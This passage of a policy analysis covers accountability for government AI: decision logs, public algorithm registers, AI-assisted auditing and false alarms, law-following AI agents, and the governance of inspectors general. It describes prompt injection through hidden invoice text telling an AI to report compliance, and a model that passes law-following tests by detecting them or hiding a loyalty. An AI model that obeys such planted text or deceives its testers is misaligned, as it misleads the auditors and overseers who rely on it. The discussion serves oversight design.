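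The White House budget office's rules for high-impact AI do not clearly fill the gap. The National Law Review's list of required practices does not include a log of each decision. Agencies would struggle to hear the appeals that the rules require without some record, but a very brief one might be enough. Agencies had 365 days to document that they were following the practices, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, as long as the agency makes the waiver public.

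### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo's proposed dossier would give documents about government AI a firmer place in American law. A log covers individual decisions, while the dossier covers the system that makes them. Besides the change log, the responsible officials' names and the supplier's restrictions, it would set out:

- what the system is for, and whether it advises or decides;
- where its data came from, with any known gaps;
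- how accurate it is, including for different groups of people;
- how testers tried to make it fail, and which weaknesses remain;
- how the agency will notice if it starts to perform worse;
- what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision afterwards.

A system that sorts the post would need very little of this documentation, while one that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a lot. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file that a court examines when somebody challenges an agency's action. The agency would have to preserve and disclose it like the rest of the record, and people could challenge a decision on the grounds that the dossier was inadequate. If a supplier claimed trade secrecy, a judge could let the challenger's experts see the documents in confidence.

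Caputo would require the agency to announce material changes to a model, including changes in its reasoning or in its effect on particular groups, and to update the dossier each time. The rule against one town would probably not count as material based on overall results, since it lowers the national approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. It would count as a change in reasoning, but the agency's tests would reveal that change only if they included that town.

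The agency would write the dossier itself, so somebody would need to check it against the logs. For this, Caputo suggests internal audit units, IGs and GAO, and a central reviewer for the most consequential systems, possibly within the Office of Management and Budget. That office withheld money from the IGs' council in 2025, so it would be a poor choice as the only reviewer.

### Privacy, secrecy and surveillance

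Storage is the smallest cost of keeping logs. If the log of each benefits claim took up 100 kilobytes, roughly 40 pages of text, the logs of a million claims would fit on one ordinary memory card. An AI agent that works for hours would produce far more, but storing it still wouldn't cost enough to justify keeping nothing. Paying people to keep the logs secure and searchable would probably cost more than the disks.

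Privacy is a much harder problem. Benefit logs contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the details an auditor needs. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and calculates the chain from their fingerprints, so the agency can later erase the contents and the chain will still pass its check. The erasure becomes a new entry. An auditor could then confirm that a decision was made and what it was, but could no longer read the application behind it.

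Police forces and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons for secrecy, and suppliers want to protect their products. Fingerprints let an agency commit to a record without showing it to anyone. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. But if the agency decides which entries an auditor may open, it can withhold the incriminating ones.

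A complete log also makes it easier to watch staff. In one of the National Archives' examples, a security department uses an employee's AI history to investigate him. A manager could do the same to find out who had asked an AI system how to contact the inspector general, or who had looked up the director's contracts the day before somebody called the hotline. A searchable log could expose employees whose identities the IG has to protect. An official could also search everything citizens had told a benefits chatbot for signs of their political views.

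An agency could reduce these risks by deleting employees' private research and rough drafts much sooner than instructions that lead to official action, which it would keep for years. The Archives' narrow definition of a record has some merit here. The agency could also require an outside body's approval before anyone searched the log for a named person, and record every search in the same chain. A director who searched for the employee who had reported her would then leave evidence of the search.

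## Public registers of government algorithms

Algorithm registers are public lists of the algorithms and AI systems that government bodies use, with a short description of each. Auditors are supposed to be able to use them to decide which systems' logs to request. Several governments have introduced registers since 2020, but most let each agency decide what to list and how risky each entry is.

### What an entry contains

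In the Dutch Algorithm Register, an agency describes each algorithm on a standard form. The Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament from December of that year, lists the main fields:

- the purpose of the algorithm, its effect on people, and how the agency tells them about it;
- how officials use the results, and how they can check and correct them;
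- whether the agency looked for risks such as discrimination, and what it did about them;
- which formal impact assessment it carried out, if any;
- the legal basis.

The US entries for Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents use to identify people in the street, show what such a form can reveal. Journalists discovered the app in mid-2025. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory for 2025, with entries for the app from the border agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The entries named the supplier, NEC, previously unknown to the public, and both agencies classed the app as high-impact. ICE had been using it since May 2025 but reported that it had not yet finished an impact assessment. White House rules require one before launch, although agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were complying.

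A journalist could base a story on this entry, and an inspector general (IG) could ask ICE for the unfinished assessment. Someone the app misidentified would know which agency and company to name in a complaint. But the entry appeared about eight months after ICE agents started using the app, and it doesn't show whom they scanned.

An auditor can also check an entry against other evidence. If an agency claims that a person carefully reviews every decision, for example, the auditor can use the payroll to check whether the agency has enough staff to do that.

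### How a citizen would find an entry

Most people will look at a register only if something points them to it. Dutch agencies often use automated risk selection, software that picks out files for officials to check. According to the interior ministry's letter of November 2025, if such a check leads to a decision against someone, the decision must mention the risk selection and should preferably link to general information about the software, such as its register entry.

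Suppose a shopkeeper has to repay a subsidy, and the letter tells her that software flagged her file. She could learn from the software's entry in the public register what it is for and whether the agency tested it for discrimination, and then appeal. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that Dutch courts require agencies to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision without waiting for a request. She could also ask for more of the underlying data if she needed it to appeal.

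A person affected by a government decision may never learn that software was involved. The ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) responds to a study in which public bodies said that their decisions did not mention risk selection, though some were working on changing this. They also said they did not keep the results. This protects people from being permanently labelled as suspicious, but it leaves auditors with no selection results to check. The study was small, so other bodies may do better.

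### The Dutch figures

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's highest audit body, asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. Its report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, found that they were using or had used 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public algorithm register. The police had the most systems, 23, followed by the UWV, an agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, with 10. About two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal work, for example by turning speech into text. The organisations did not know whether 35% of the systems in use met expectations. For more than half of all the systems, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

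The 5% figure understates how complete the register was, because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already stopped using another 141. Verboeket and van den Brink put the number in regular use at 120, and more than four in five of those were missing from the register even if every registered system was among them. They also point out that a third of the systems reported as high-risk had not had an impact assessment.

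The register has grown quickly since then. It held 675 algorithms at the start of 2025, about 1,000 in September and 1,214 in December, when the entries came from 300 organisations. Agencies had classed 31 of the December entries as high-risk AI systems and 572 as "impactful", which usually means that they have direct legal effects for citizens. The other 611 were in neither category.

In August 2025 the Dutch government acknowledged that registration was progressing too slowly and that high-risk systems lacked adequate oversight as a result, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). But in a letter of September 2025, the interior ministry declined to make registration a legal duty for the time being. It preferred to develop standards against which independent auditors could check an agency's use of algorithms.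 It also asked the government's internal auditors to examine the quality and completeness of the register, with results due in the second quarter of 2026.

Dutch ministries had promised parliament that they would register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. All of them reported doing so, according to the interior ministry's annual report on central government operations, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* (2026). They registered eight high-risk systems and 160 impactful algorithms that year, and still had 90 impactful algorithms to register, down from 312 a year earlier. The finance ministry, which includes the tax authority involved in the childcare benefits scandal, accounted for 62 of the 90.

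These figures exclude the police, the armed forces and independent agencies such as the UWV. The ministries met their target without counting the two biggest users of AI in the Court of Audit's survey.

### Other countries' schemes

| Scheme | Who must register | Main exemptions | Who checks | If a body doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Nobody by law; ministries have agreed to | Entries that would harm investigations or help people evade checks | The agency itself; internal auditors from 2025 | Pressure from parliament |
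| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some other public bodies, by government policy | National security and other sensitive information | The department and the central digital team | No legal penalty |
| US AI inventories | Most federal agencies, by law | Intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and national security systems | The White House budget office, GAO and IGs | Audit findings and questions from Congress |
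| Canadian impact assessments | Federal departments that automate decisions about people, by government directive | National security systems | The department and the Treasury Board | Administrative measures by the Treasury Board |
| EU high-risk database | Suppliers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them, by law | Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section | National regulators | Fines for suppliers; public bodies may not use an unregistered system |

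Britain made its standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. In January 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records. Nobody could calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems should have been registered, but 33 was clearly low for a government of that size. Campaigners had already learned more from a freedom of information request than from the register. The request showed in late 2024 that software the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag benefit claims for fraud checks selected people unevenly by age, disability and nationality.

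The American inventory is far longer, but the number of entries doesn't measure compliance either. Agencies may keep some uses off the public list, and the Small Business Administration left out its fraud-detection pilot.

In Canada, a federal department that wants to use software to make or support decisions about people must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision by a person. The department must also publish the results of the assessment. By 2025, departments had published only a few dozen assessments. In November 2025, the government opened a broader register of about 400 systems, many of which probably never needed an assessment because they aren't used in decisions about individuals.

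The European Union has the strictest rules on paper, but they have barely taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the logging duties until December 2027. Registration depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed until then too.

### The incentive to classify systems as low-risk

In all these schemes, the organisation that would have to do the extra work first decides whether it is necessary. The organisations in the Dutch survey classed most of their systems as "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, the vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, said there was "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk" and avoid the full requirements. He called for some form of outside control.

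It is hard for outsiders to tell why a ministry's list of unregistered algorithms shrinks. At the end of 2024, the Dutch education ministry reported that it still had six high-risk systems and 100 impactful algorithms to register. It registered none of either kind in 2025, but by the end of that year its list had no high-risk systems and only ten impactful algorithms. The first numbers may have been rough estimates, and the ministry may have looked more closely and found most of the systems harmless. Reclassifying systems to avoid the work of registering them would have produced the same figures. *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* notes that such totals change because taking stock of algorithms is continuous work, but it doesn't explain what happened to these systems.

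Some underreporting is probably unintentional. The researchers who interviewed Dutch public bodies about risk selection thought that agencies might not recognise all their tools as risk selection, because the definition is unclear. For example, an agency that sorts applications by complexity may not think of this as profiling.

A register can also grow without much progress on the systems that matter most. The Dutch justice ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) reported in July that the justice and migration ministries and their agencies had published 32 entries, 18 of them for less important algorithms that they didn't have to publish. Of the 32 algorithms they did have to publish, 18 were still missing, including seven of ten high-risk systems.

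One remedy would be to make agencies publish their reasons whenever they decide that a system is not high-risk. The EU's AI Act originally required something like this from suppliers, who had to register a system in a high-risk field even if they decided it was exempt, for example because it only did a narrow preparatory task. The European Commission's 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus would have removed that duty, but the member states' governments wanted to keep it. Without such entries, auditors have to search contracts and software licences for wrongly exempted systems, which takes much longer.

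### Police, migration and security

Governments often have the best excuse for secrecy about the systems that could do the most harm if misused. In the Netherlands, the justice ministry allows agencies to withhold information from the register in exceptional cases, such as when publishing it would undermine criminal investigations, and the agencies then keep an internal record. Agencies can also leave out risk indicators that fraudsters could use to adapt their behaviour, or withhold the whole entry, if they can justify it.

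The concern about fraudsters is a good reason to hide the thresholds that trigger a check, but it rarely justifies hiding that the software exists. If a tax office announced that it checks every deduction above €5,000, it would soon receive many claims just below that amount.

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from several government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government would not publish the risk model, partly because people might adapt to it. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

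The EU database will put police, migration and border systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. If a European police force used Mobile Fortify, it would probably be in that section, and the public would not have learned the supplier's name from the database. A closed list can still help a watchdog that has the right to read all of it. The Dutch arrangement for exceptional cases is weaker, because each agency keeps its own record and an auditor has to know to ask for it.

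### A government that intends abuse

Suppose the benefits agency with the hidden rule against one town had to write a register entry. It could truthfully state that a language model drafts decisions on claims, that officials approve every letter, and that tests found no discrimination between men and women. The entry would omit the rule, and the people who knew about it would have no reason to add it.

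Registers also work less well for general-purpose AI. An agency can describe a fraud-detection model once because it has a single use, but anyone using a chatbot or an AI agent can give it a new use by typing a new instruction. The Department of Veterans Affairs' chatbots, for instance, became tools for writing clinical notes without anyone buying a new system. If an official told an agent to look for critics of the minister among grant applicants, there would be nothing that looked like a new system to register.

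A minister willing to break the law can also leave a system out of the register, or call it a matter of national security. The executive usually runs the register and could shut it down, much as Oversight.gov went offline in 2025. Copies held by libraries or the legislature would preserve the old entries, but nobody could force the government to add new ones.

A register is more useful against officials who want to follow the rules, or at least appear to. Someone in the agency has to write each entry, and a civil servant who knows that an entry is false can report it or refuse to sign it. If the case reaches court, investigators can compare the entry with the system's instructions, and a false description may be easier to prove than a political motive.

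An omission from a register can be easier to prove than bias. An auditor may need thousands of test claims and a working copy of the model to show that a system is biased. She needs only a search of the register, and evidence that the system is high-risk and in use, to show that a public body should have registered it and didn't. Under the EU's rules, that omission would be enough to make the system's use unlawful. The Dutch and British registers lack this advantage because neither makes it illegal to use an unlisted system.

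## Using AI to carry out audits

Complete logs and registers would give an inspector general (IG) far more material than her staff could read. Audit offices have begun to use AI for some of the reading, mostly to sort documents and pick out suspicious payments.

### Tools in use

The IG's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, to go through interview transcripts, questionnaire answers and inspectors' observations when it inspects health facilities, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). The office also used the chatbot in a national review of patients held against their will for mental health reasons, according to *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). For that review, 119 facilities submitted their local policies, about a fifth of which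 were incomplete, unsigned or both.

VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes another tool, which transcribes and summarises recorded interviews. Staff must test new tools on public data before using them on the department's records, and a subcommittee monitors each use. The document gives no error rates. Task & Purpose reported that the office's January 2026 warning about the department's own chatbots cited research in which AI introduced errors or left out correct data in 1% to 3% of cases involving patient records. Summarising an interview is a different task, but if a nurse mentions a falsified record once in two hours, a summary that leaves it out misses evidence the inspector needs. She can use the summary to find her way around the transcript, but she still has to read the whole transcript.

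The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) has published more results. Congress created it in 2020 to oversee more than $5 trillion in relief spending, and ten inspectors general sit on it. It was due to close in September 2025, but Congress gave it $88 million and extended it to 2034, according to Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025). It now also oversees programmes funded by the law that extended it.

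PRAC's analysts combine records from different programmes and look for bank accounts, email addresses and phone numbers that supposedly unrelated applicants share. In one case, 100 applicants filed 450 applications across 24 states and obtained $2.6 million. Like the four contracts in the housing office, each application could look normal on its own. PRAC's *About the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence* describes a larger search in 2023, which found more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers used to obtain $5.4 billion in loans and grants.

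Recoveries are much smaller, at just over $500 million (PRAC, 2026), or about 0.01% of the spending the committee was created to oversee. One risk model, built for a $91 billion pension programme, led to recoveries of $261.9 million, which may be more than half of the total. Much of the rest of the stolen money is probably gone, so the committee now wants to screen applications before payment.

The US Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) has built a "Fraud Prevention Engine", trained on more than 5 million pandemic applications, which can review about 20,000 applications a second. It is still a proof of concept. PRAC's director, Ken Dieffenbach, told a House committee that the engine would have flagged at least tens of billions of dollars in fraudulent claims if it had existed when the pandemic began, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention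 AI engine* (2026). It could not have existed then, because it was trained on applications that people had not yet filed. PRAC's own announcement refers more cautiously to payments flagged "for further scrutiny", and doesn't give the share of honest applications the engine would have flagged.

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the federal government, uses several programs to screen contracts. Alice, which came from the federal comptroller's office, scans new tender documents every day and emails auditors about possible irregularities, such as a condition that only one company could meet. Adele examines bids in electronic auctions and can show that supposed rivals used the same internet address. Sofia scans an auditor's draft and points out relevant facts about the companies it names. Alice's great advantage is that auditors can object before the government signs a contract.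 The comptroller's office has credited Alice with getting tenders worth billions of reais suspended or cancelled, but that isn't the amount saved, since the government may later buy the same goods at nearly the same price.

### Continuous auditing and its false alarms

AI audit tools move towards what auditors call continuous auditing, in which software reads every transaction or log entry as it arrives, rather than an auditor visiting once a year and taking a sample. The software flags entries that break a rule or look unusual. People then collect the documents, question those involved and decide whether anything is wrong.

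In the housing office, one rule might flag any firm that wins several contracts within a month, each just below the $250,000 limit. The software would have flagged the brother's firm on the day the contracts appeared, and the IG could have acted before the firm received any money, even if the clerk had never called.

Written rules catch only the schemes their writers anticipated. A trained model can flag payments that are unusual in other ways, but because it learns from past cases, it tends to flag problems in areas auditors have already examined. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, warned the same House committee that searching for fraud in flawed data will produce poor results.

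The bigger difficulty is that improper payments are rare. Suppose software checks a million payments, of which 1,000 are improper, and flags 95% of the improper ones and 1% of the proper ones.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| All payments | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged payments, or about 9%, are improper. The software is quite accurate, but proper payments outnumber improper ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

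Someone has to investigate each flag. If that takes four hours, the 10,940 flags would occupy 26 people for a year. By May 2026, Cabinet departments' IG offices had lost an average of 19% of their staff. A cut of that size would leave 21 people, who could investigate 8,925 flags in a year. The remaining flags would include about 175 improper payments.

The software would still be very useful. If the same 21 people checked 8,925 payments at random, they would find about nine improper ones, compared with about 775 if they checked payments the software had flagged. But a government that cut the investigators because it had bought the software would lose most of this benefit.

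A small office could set the software to flag fewer payments. If it then wrongly flagged only 0.1% of proper payments but detected 70% of improper ones, it would produce 1,699 flags, 41% of them correct, and four people could handle them all. But it would miss 300 improper payments instead of 50. Because this setting determines how much wrongdoing the office will overlook, an IG should probably choose it herself and publish it.

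False alarms also affect people entitled to their money. If an agency stopped every flagged payment automatically, it would hold up more than ten proper payments for each improper one. Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and treated automated flags as debts.

Most of this software is also designed to detect members of the public who cheat the government. PRAC's engine examines applicants, so it would not detect a minister's order to an agency to refuse one town's claims, because the wrongdoing would be in the refusals and the instructions behind them. The same methods could work on officials' orders and approvals, but somebody would have to collect those records and decide to search them.

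### When the auditor and the agency use the same model

An agency may screen its own payments with AI before an auditor's AI checks them again. Using both systems is much better than using one if they make mistakes on different payments.

Suppose each misses 10% of improper payments. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Of 1,000 improper payments, ten get past both. But if the agency and the auditor use the same model, a payment that fools one check will often fool the other. With a miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between the misses, the share that both miss is:

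*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so 55 improper payments get past both checks instead of ten. Once a payment has got past the agency, the auditor has a 55% chance of missing it too. With a correlation of 1, 100 improper payments get past both checks, and the second check adds nothing.

The VA is an example of how easily an agency and its inspectors could end up using the same AI product. Copilot Chat is one of the chatbots available to VA clinicians, according to VA OIG, which also uses it. The clinicians and the inspectors use it for different jobs, so their mistakes may have little in common. The risk of shared mistakes would be greater if a clinician used the chatbot to write a patient's notes and an inspector then used it to check whether the notes were sound.

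Buying a model from another company should help, though models trained on much the same text may miss the same things. Simple written rules and human readers are likely to differ more in what they miss. An IG can also measure the problem by planting 200 invented improper payments and counting how many get past both systems. She should expect about two if the systems' misses are unrelated, and about 11 if the correlation between them is 0.5. Searching the unflagged payments for real misses would be far less practical. In the million-payment example, only about one unflagged payment in 20,000 is improper, so she would need to sample nearly 60,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

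### Who controls the auditing software

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to decide which Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts were "munchable", meaning that they could be canceled. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* describes how vague instructions led the model to flag several contracts for internet services on the grounds that the VA could probably provide its own connection. The instructions exempted outside financial audits and compliance reviews, but whoever wrote that exemption could just as easily have left it out.

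An IG's audit software could be controlled in the same way as DOGE's review, even though that review was not an independent audit. Someone writes the software's instructions, sets its threshold and chooses which records it reads. If the department's technicians run it, they may be able to see what the auditors are searching for. The department can also cut off the data. When Homeland Security closed databases to its IG, any software that depended on them would have stopped producing flags. An IG who relies on continuous auditing therefore needs to be alerted when data is missing as well as when it looks suspicious.

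People can also manipulate what the software reads. A language model takes in its instructions and the documents it is checking as text, and it can confuse the two. A supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white letters on a white page so that people don't see it, with an instruction for any AI system to report the invoice as compliant. Computer scientists call this prompt injection. An official could do the same in a memo that she expects an auditor's chatbot to summarise. Developers have made such attacks harder but haven't ruled them out, so an auditor should compare important documents with records from elsewhere, such as the treasury's list of payments, and have people read a random sample in full.

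Officials can also evade the software without hidden text. Once the regional director knows that it looks for contracts just under $250,000, she can split the work into seven contracts of different sizes and spread them over six months and three firms. Keeping the exact rules secret helps for a while. So does changing them, as long as the IG records each change so that nobody can quietly switch off a rule to protect a friend.

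A system that catches fraud can also be used against political opponents. Suppose an official runs the software from the earlier example on 10,000 opposition donors who have each received one payment from the government. Even if all 10,000 payments were proper, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 flags. The official could publish the names and truthfully say that the government's fraud software had flagged them. PRAC's ability to link bank accounts, email addresses and phone numbers would be even more useful to someone who wanted to know who was helping whom. There is no evidence that anyone has used PRAC's system in this way.

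It would be safer to let the software screen whole programmes and to require outside approval for any search that starts with a list of names. An auditor could then check whether investigators had followed up flags on the government's critics more often than equally suspicious flags on other people. This would only work if whoever gave the approval was independent of the official asking for it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

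Even a continuous audit usually finds an illegal order only after software has carried it out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should refuse such orders. An agent would be loyal to the official it works for, but only within the law. An agent without that limit, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", might obey the law when breaking it would get the official into trouble, but would break the law whenever it expected to get away with it.

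Their main argument is that the law restrains human officials partly through fear of personal punishment, which does not work on software. They give the example of a prisoner who will go blind without a daily medicine. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, to punish him for a disrespectful remark. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not legally a person, the state may be immune, and the agent deceived the medical staff.

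The remedy is to keep AI agents out of certain government jobs until they pass a test of whether they follow the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that agents must obey the law even when somebody orders them to break it. Courts could also cancel official acts by agents without this limit, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with agents that had not passed the test.

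Older proposals of this kind usually assumed that programmers must translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no existing training method guarantees that a model will obey the law. A model that detects that it is being tested, or has a hidden loyalty, might pass the test and later obey an illegal order.

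A refusal may not accomplish much by itself. If the agent in the housing office refuses to split the contract, the director can reword her request, try another system or create the four contracts herself. A stronger design would also report the refusal to the IG, with the relevant part of the log, in place of the clerk's phone call. The report should probably come from separate software that the director cannot switch off. It should go to a named office, because an agent that could contact anyone might misunderstand a situation and send confidential files to a newspaper.

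Reports would also bring back the problem of false alarms. If an agency's AI agents received a million instructions a year, 1,000 of them unlawful, and were as accurate as the payment software, the IG would get 10,940 reports. VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 21,365 contacts with its hotline in six months, so a large office could handle that many reports, but a small one could not. An agent could reduce the number by reporting only clear or repeated cases, or by first asking the official to explain the legal basis for the order, though asking would give a dishonest official a chance to invent one.

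### Error, legitimacy and who defines the law

The law is often unclear, and an AI agent that gets it wrong could hold up thousands of lawful payments. If the agent relies on its own reading of the statutes, it may reach conclusions that few lawyers would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so the agent may have no rulings to base a prediction on. The prediction would also have to ignore the chance that someone bribes the judge or hides the evidence.

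Some laws fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. The law may also not forbid actions that are harmless when one person does them but could do damage when AI systems do them at great speed or scale.

Letting software overrule an elected government may also seem undemocratic, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the alternatives are often worse. An agent with no limits serves whoever gives the orders, and an agent that follows its developer's ethics gives a private company a say in how the government works. Laws at least come from an elected legislature, and courts can settle disputes about them. This argument is good when an order is plainly criminal, but weaker when officials and the agent disagree in good faith about an obscure procurement rule. In such cases, it would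 be reasonable to let a senior official overrule the agent, provided that she signs the order and the IG receives a copy.

In the United States, the president can make an objection that is harder to answer, because he has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, normally through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that sometimes reject his interpretation. Nine months after they published, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling was about dismissing people, but a government lawyer would surely cite it against software that disobeys the president. If the agents always had to accept his interpretation, he could have his lawyers declare an order legal and the agents would carry it out.

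Giving the courts the last word concentrates power in a different way, because a single district judge could change how every AI agent in the government behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects ideas from more than forty scholars who met in August 2025, but does not present them as a consensus.

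A government with enough votes can also change the law. Hungary's parliament abolished the data protection commissioner's office by statute in 2011, and an AI agent that followed Hungarian law would have closed the office on schedule. An agent that put European law first might have refused, but it would have had to answer for itself a legal question that the European Court of Justice did not decide until 2014.

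## Proposals for who should appoint, fund and control the watchdogs

Reporting a flagged payment or a refused order helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. In the United States, that person is often an inspector general (IG), whom the president can dismiss. Watchdogs may keep quiet about wrongdoing by a president who controls them, but if nobody controls them, they may abuse their powers or do the job badly.

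There is evidence for both worries. In April 2026 the new Defense Department IG, Platte Moring, declined to investigate a matter that the secretary "indicated that he had decided not to pursue", according to *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which CREW and other groups sent to a House committee. The evidence for the other worry is that Joseph Cuffari, the homeland security IG, kept his job after a panel of his peers found that he had abused his authority.

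### The case for presidential control

IGs are unelected, but they can subpoena documents and publish findings that end careers, and some have agents who can make arrests. Defenders of presidential control argue that the president should be able to stop an IG who misuses these powers, because voters can hold him responsible. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling that lets the president dismiss members of independent commissions at will. When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, cut off money for CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, in 2025, it called IGs "corrupt" and "partisan" and said that they "in some cases, have lied to the public". CREW notes that OMB gave no evidence.

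But the president can already dismiss the IGs of large departments, and neither President Biden, who was in office when the panel reported, nor President Trump dismissed Cuffari. A president has little reason to dismiss a weak IG, who causes less trouble than a good one.

A person could reasonably want the president to be able to dismiss an IG but not to set her professional standards, withhold her funding or run the website where she publishes.

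### How inspectors general police one another

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) provides the best evidence that IGs need closer supervision. The committee, part of CIGIE, handles non-criminal complaints against IGs and their senior staff. From October 2020 to March 2025, it received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations, about three a year.

Those figures may look worse than they are, since anyone can complain and many of the complaints were probably groundless. But nobody can tell how many valid ones the committee discarded. Its standards require a lawyer to check each complaint that the programme manager considers frivolous. In January 2021 the committee's chair dropped that check, which left one employee to decide which complaints went further. Nobody documented the chair's decision.

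GAO also examined five completed investigations. The law allows 150 days for each, but the quickest took 427 days and the slowest 1,246, or nearly three and a half years. The committee has only a few staff and borrows investigators from other IGs' offices, which are often unwilling to lend them. Those offices failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports they owed on the five cases. In one case, the borrowed investigators concluded that an official had probably abused his or her authority. The committee disagreed and did not explain why in its final report. GAO did not choose the five cases at random, so they may not be typical.

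CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. Some of the more recent delay was outside the committee's control. According to CREW, the committee's chair told Congress that staff cuts at IGs' offices had slowed investigations. The committee also stopped work for 48 days in autumn 2025, when OMB's decision closed CIGIE.

A faster committee still could not discipline anyone. It sends its findings to whoever appointed the IG (the president, for a large department).

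### The bill to abolish CIGIE

House Republicans proposed a more drastic remedy in July 2026, the *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026*. It would abolish CIGIE and give many of its tasks to OMB. James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee, offered a revised text when the committee met to vote, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026). It would make these changes:

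| Task | Who does it now | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards for inspections | CIGIE | OMB's director |
| Mediate disputes between IGs over jurisdiction | CIGIE | OMB's director |
| Run oversight.gov | CIGIE | OMB's director |
| Train auditors and investigators | CIGIE | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers |
| Choose the chair of the pandemic fraud committee, PRAC | CIGIE's chair | The president |
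| Recommend candidates for IG posts | CIGIE | No one |
| Investigate complaints against IGs | Integrity Committee | No one |

*Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters pointed to GAO's findings about the Integrity Committee. Earlier that month, House members had demanded answers about IGs' failure to police their own, according to *House Demands Answers After Audit of Inspectors General* (Lucas, 2026).

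The bill would not solve that problem, because it would abolish a slow disciplinary committee without replacing it. Presidents and agency heads could still dismiss a bad IG, but they would have to do so without an independent investigation. An employee who thought an IG was protecting the department's head might have to complain to that same head.

Fifteen former IGs and acting IGs opposed the bill in a letter published by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). Three had chaired CIGIE. President Trump had dismissed several, so the signers are not neutral, but as a group they served under presidents of both parties. They accept that the system needs improvement, but object that Congress relies on IGs for neutral information and that the bill would weaken the independence that makes this information credible.

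American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) adds that OMB lacks expertise in most of an IG's work, including law enforcement. It also says that CIGIE warns Congress about threats to IGs and raises objections with the White House. In January 2025, CIGIE's chair wrote to the White House personnel office that the mass dismissals did not meet the law's requirements. OMB's director works for the president and would be unlikely to send such a letter.

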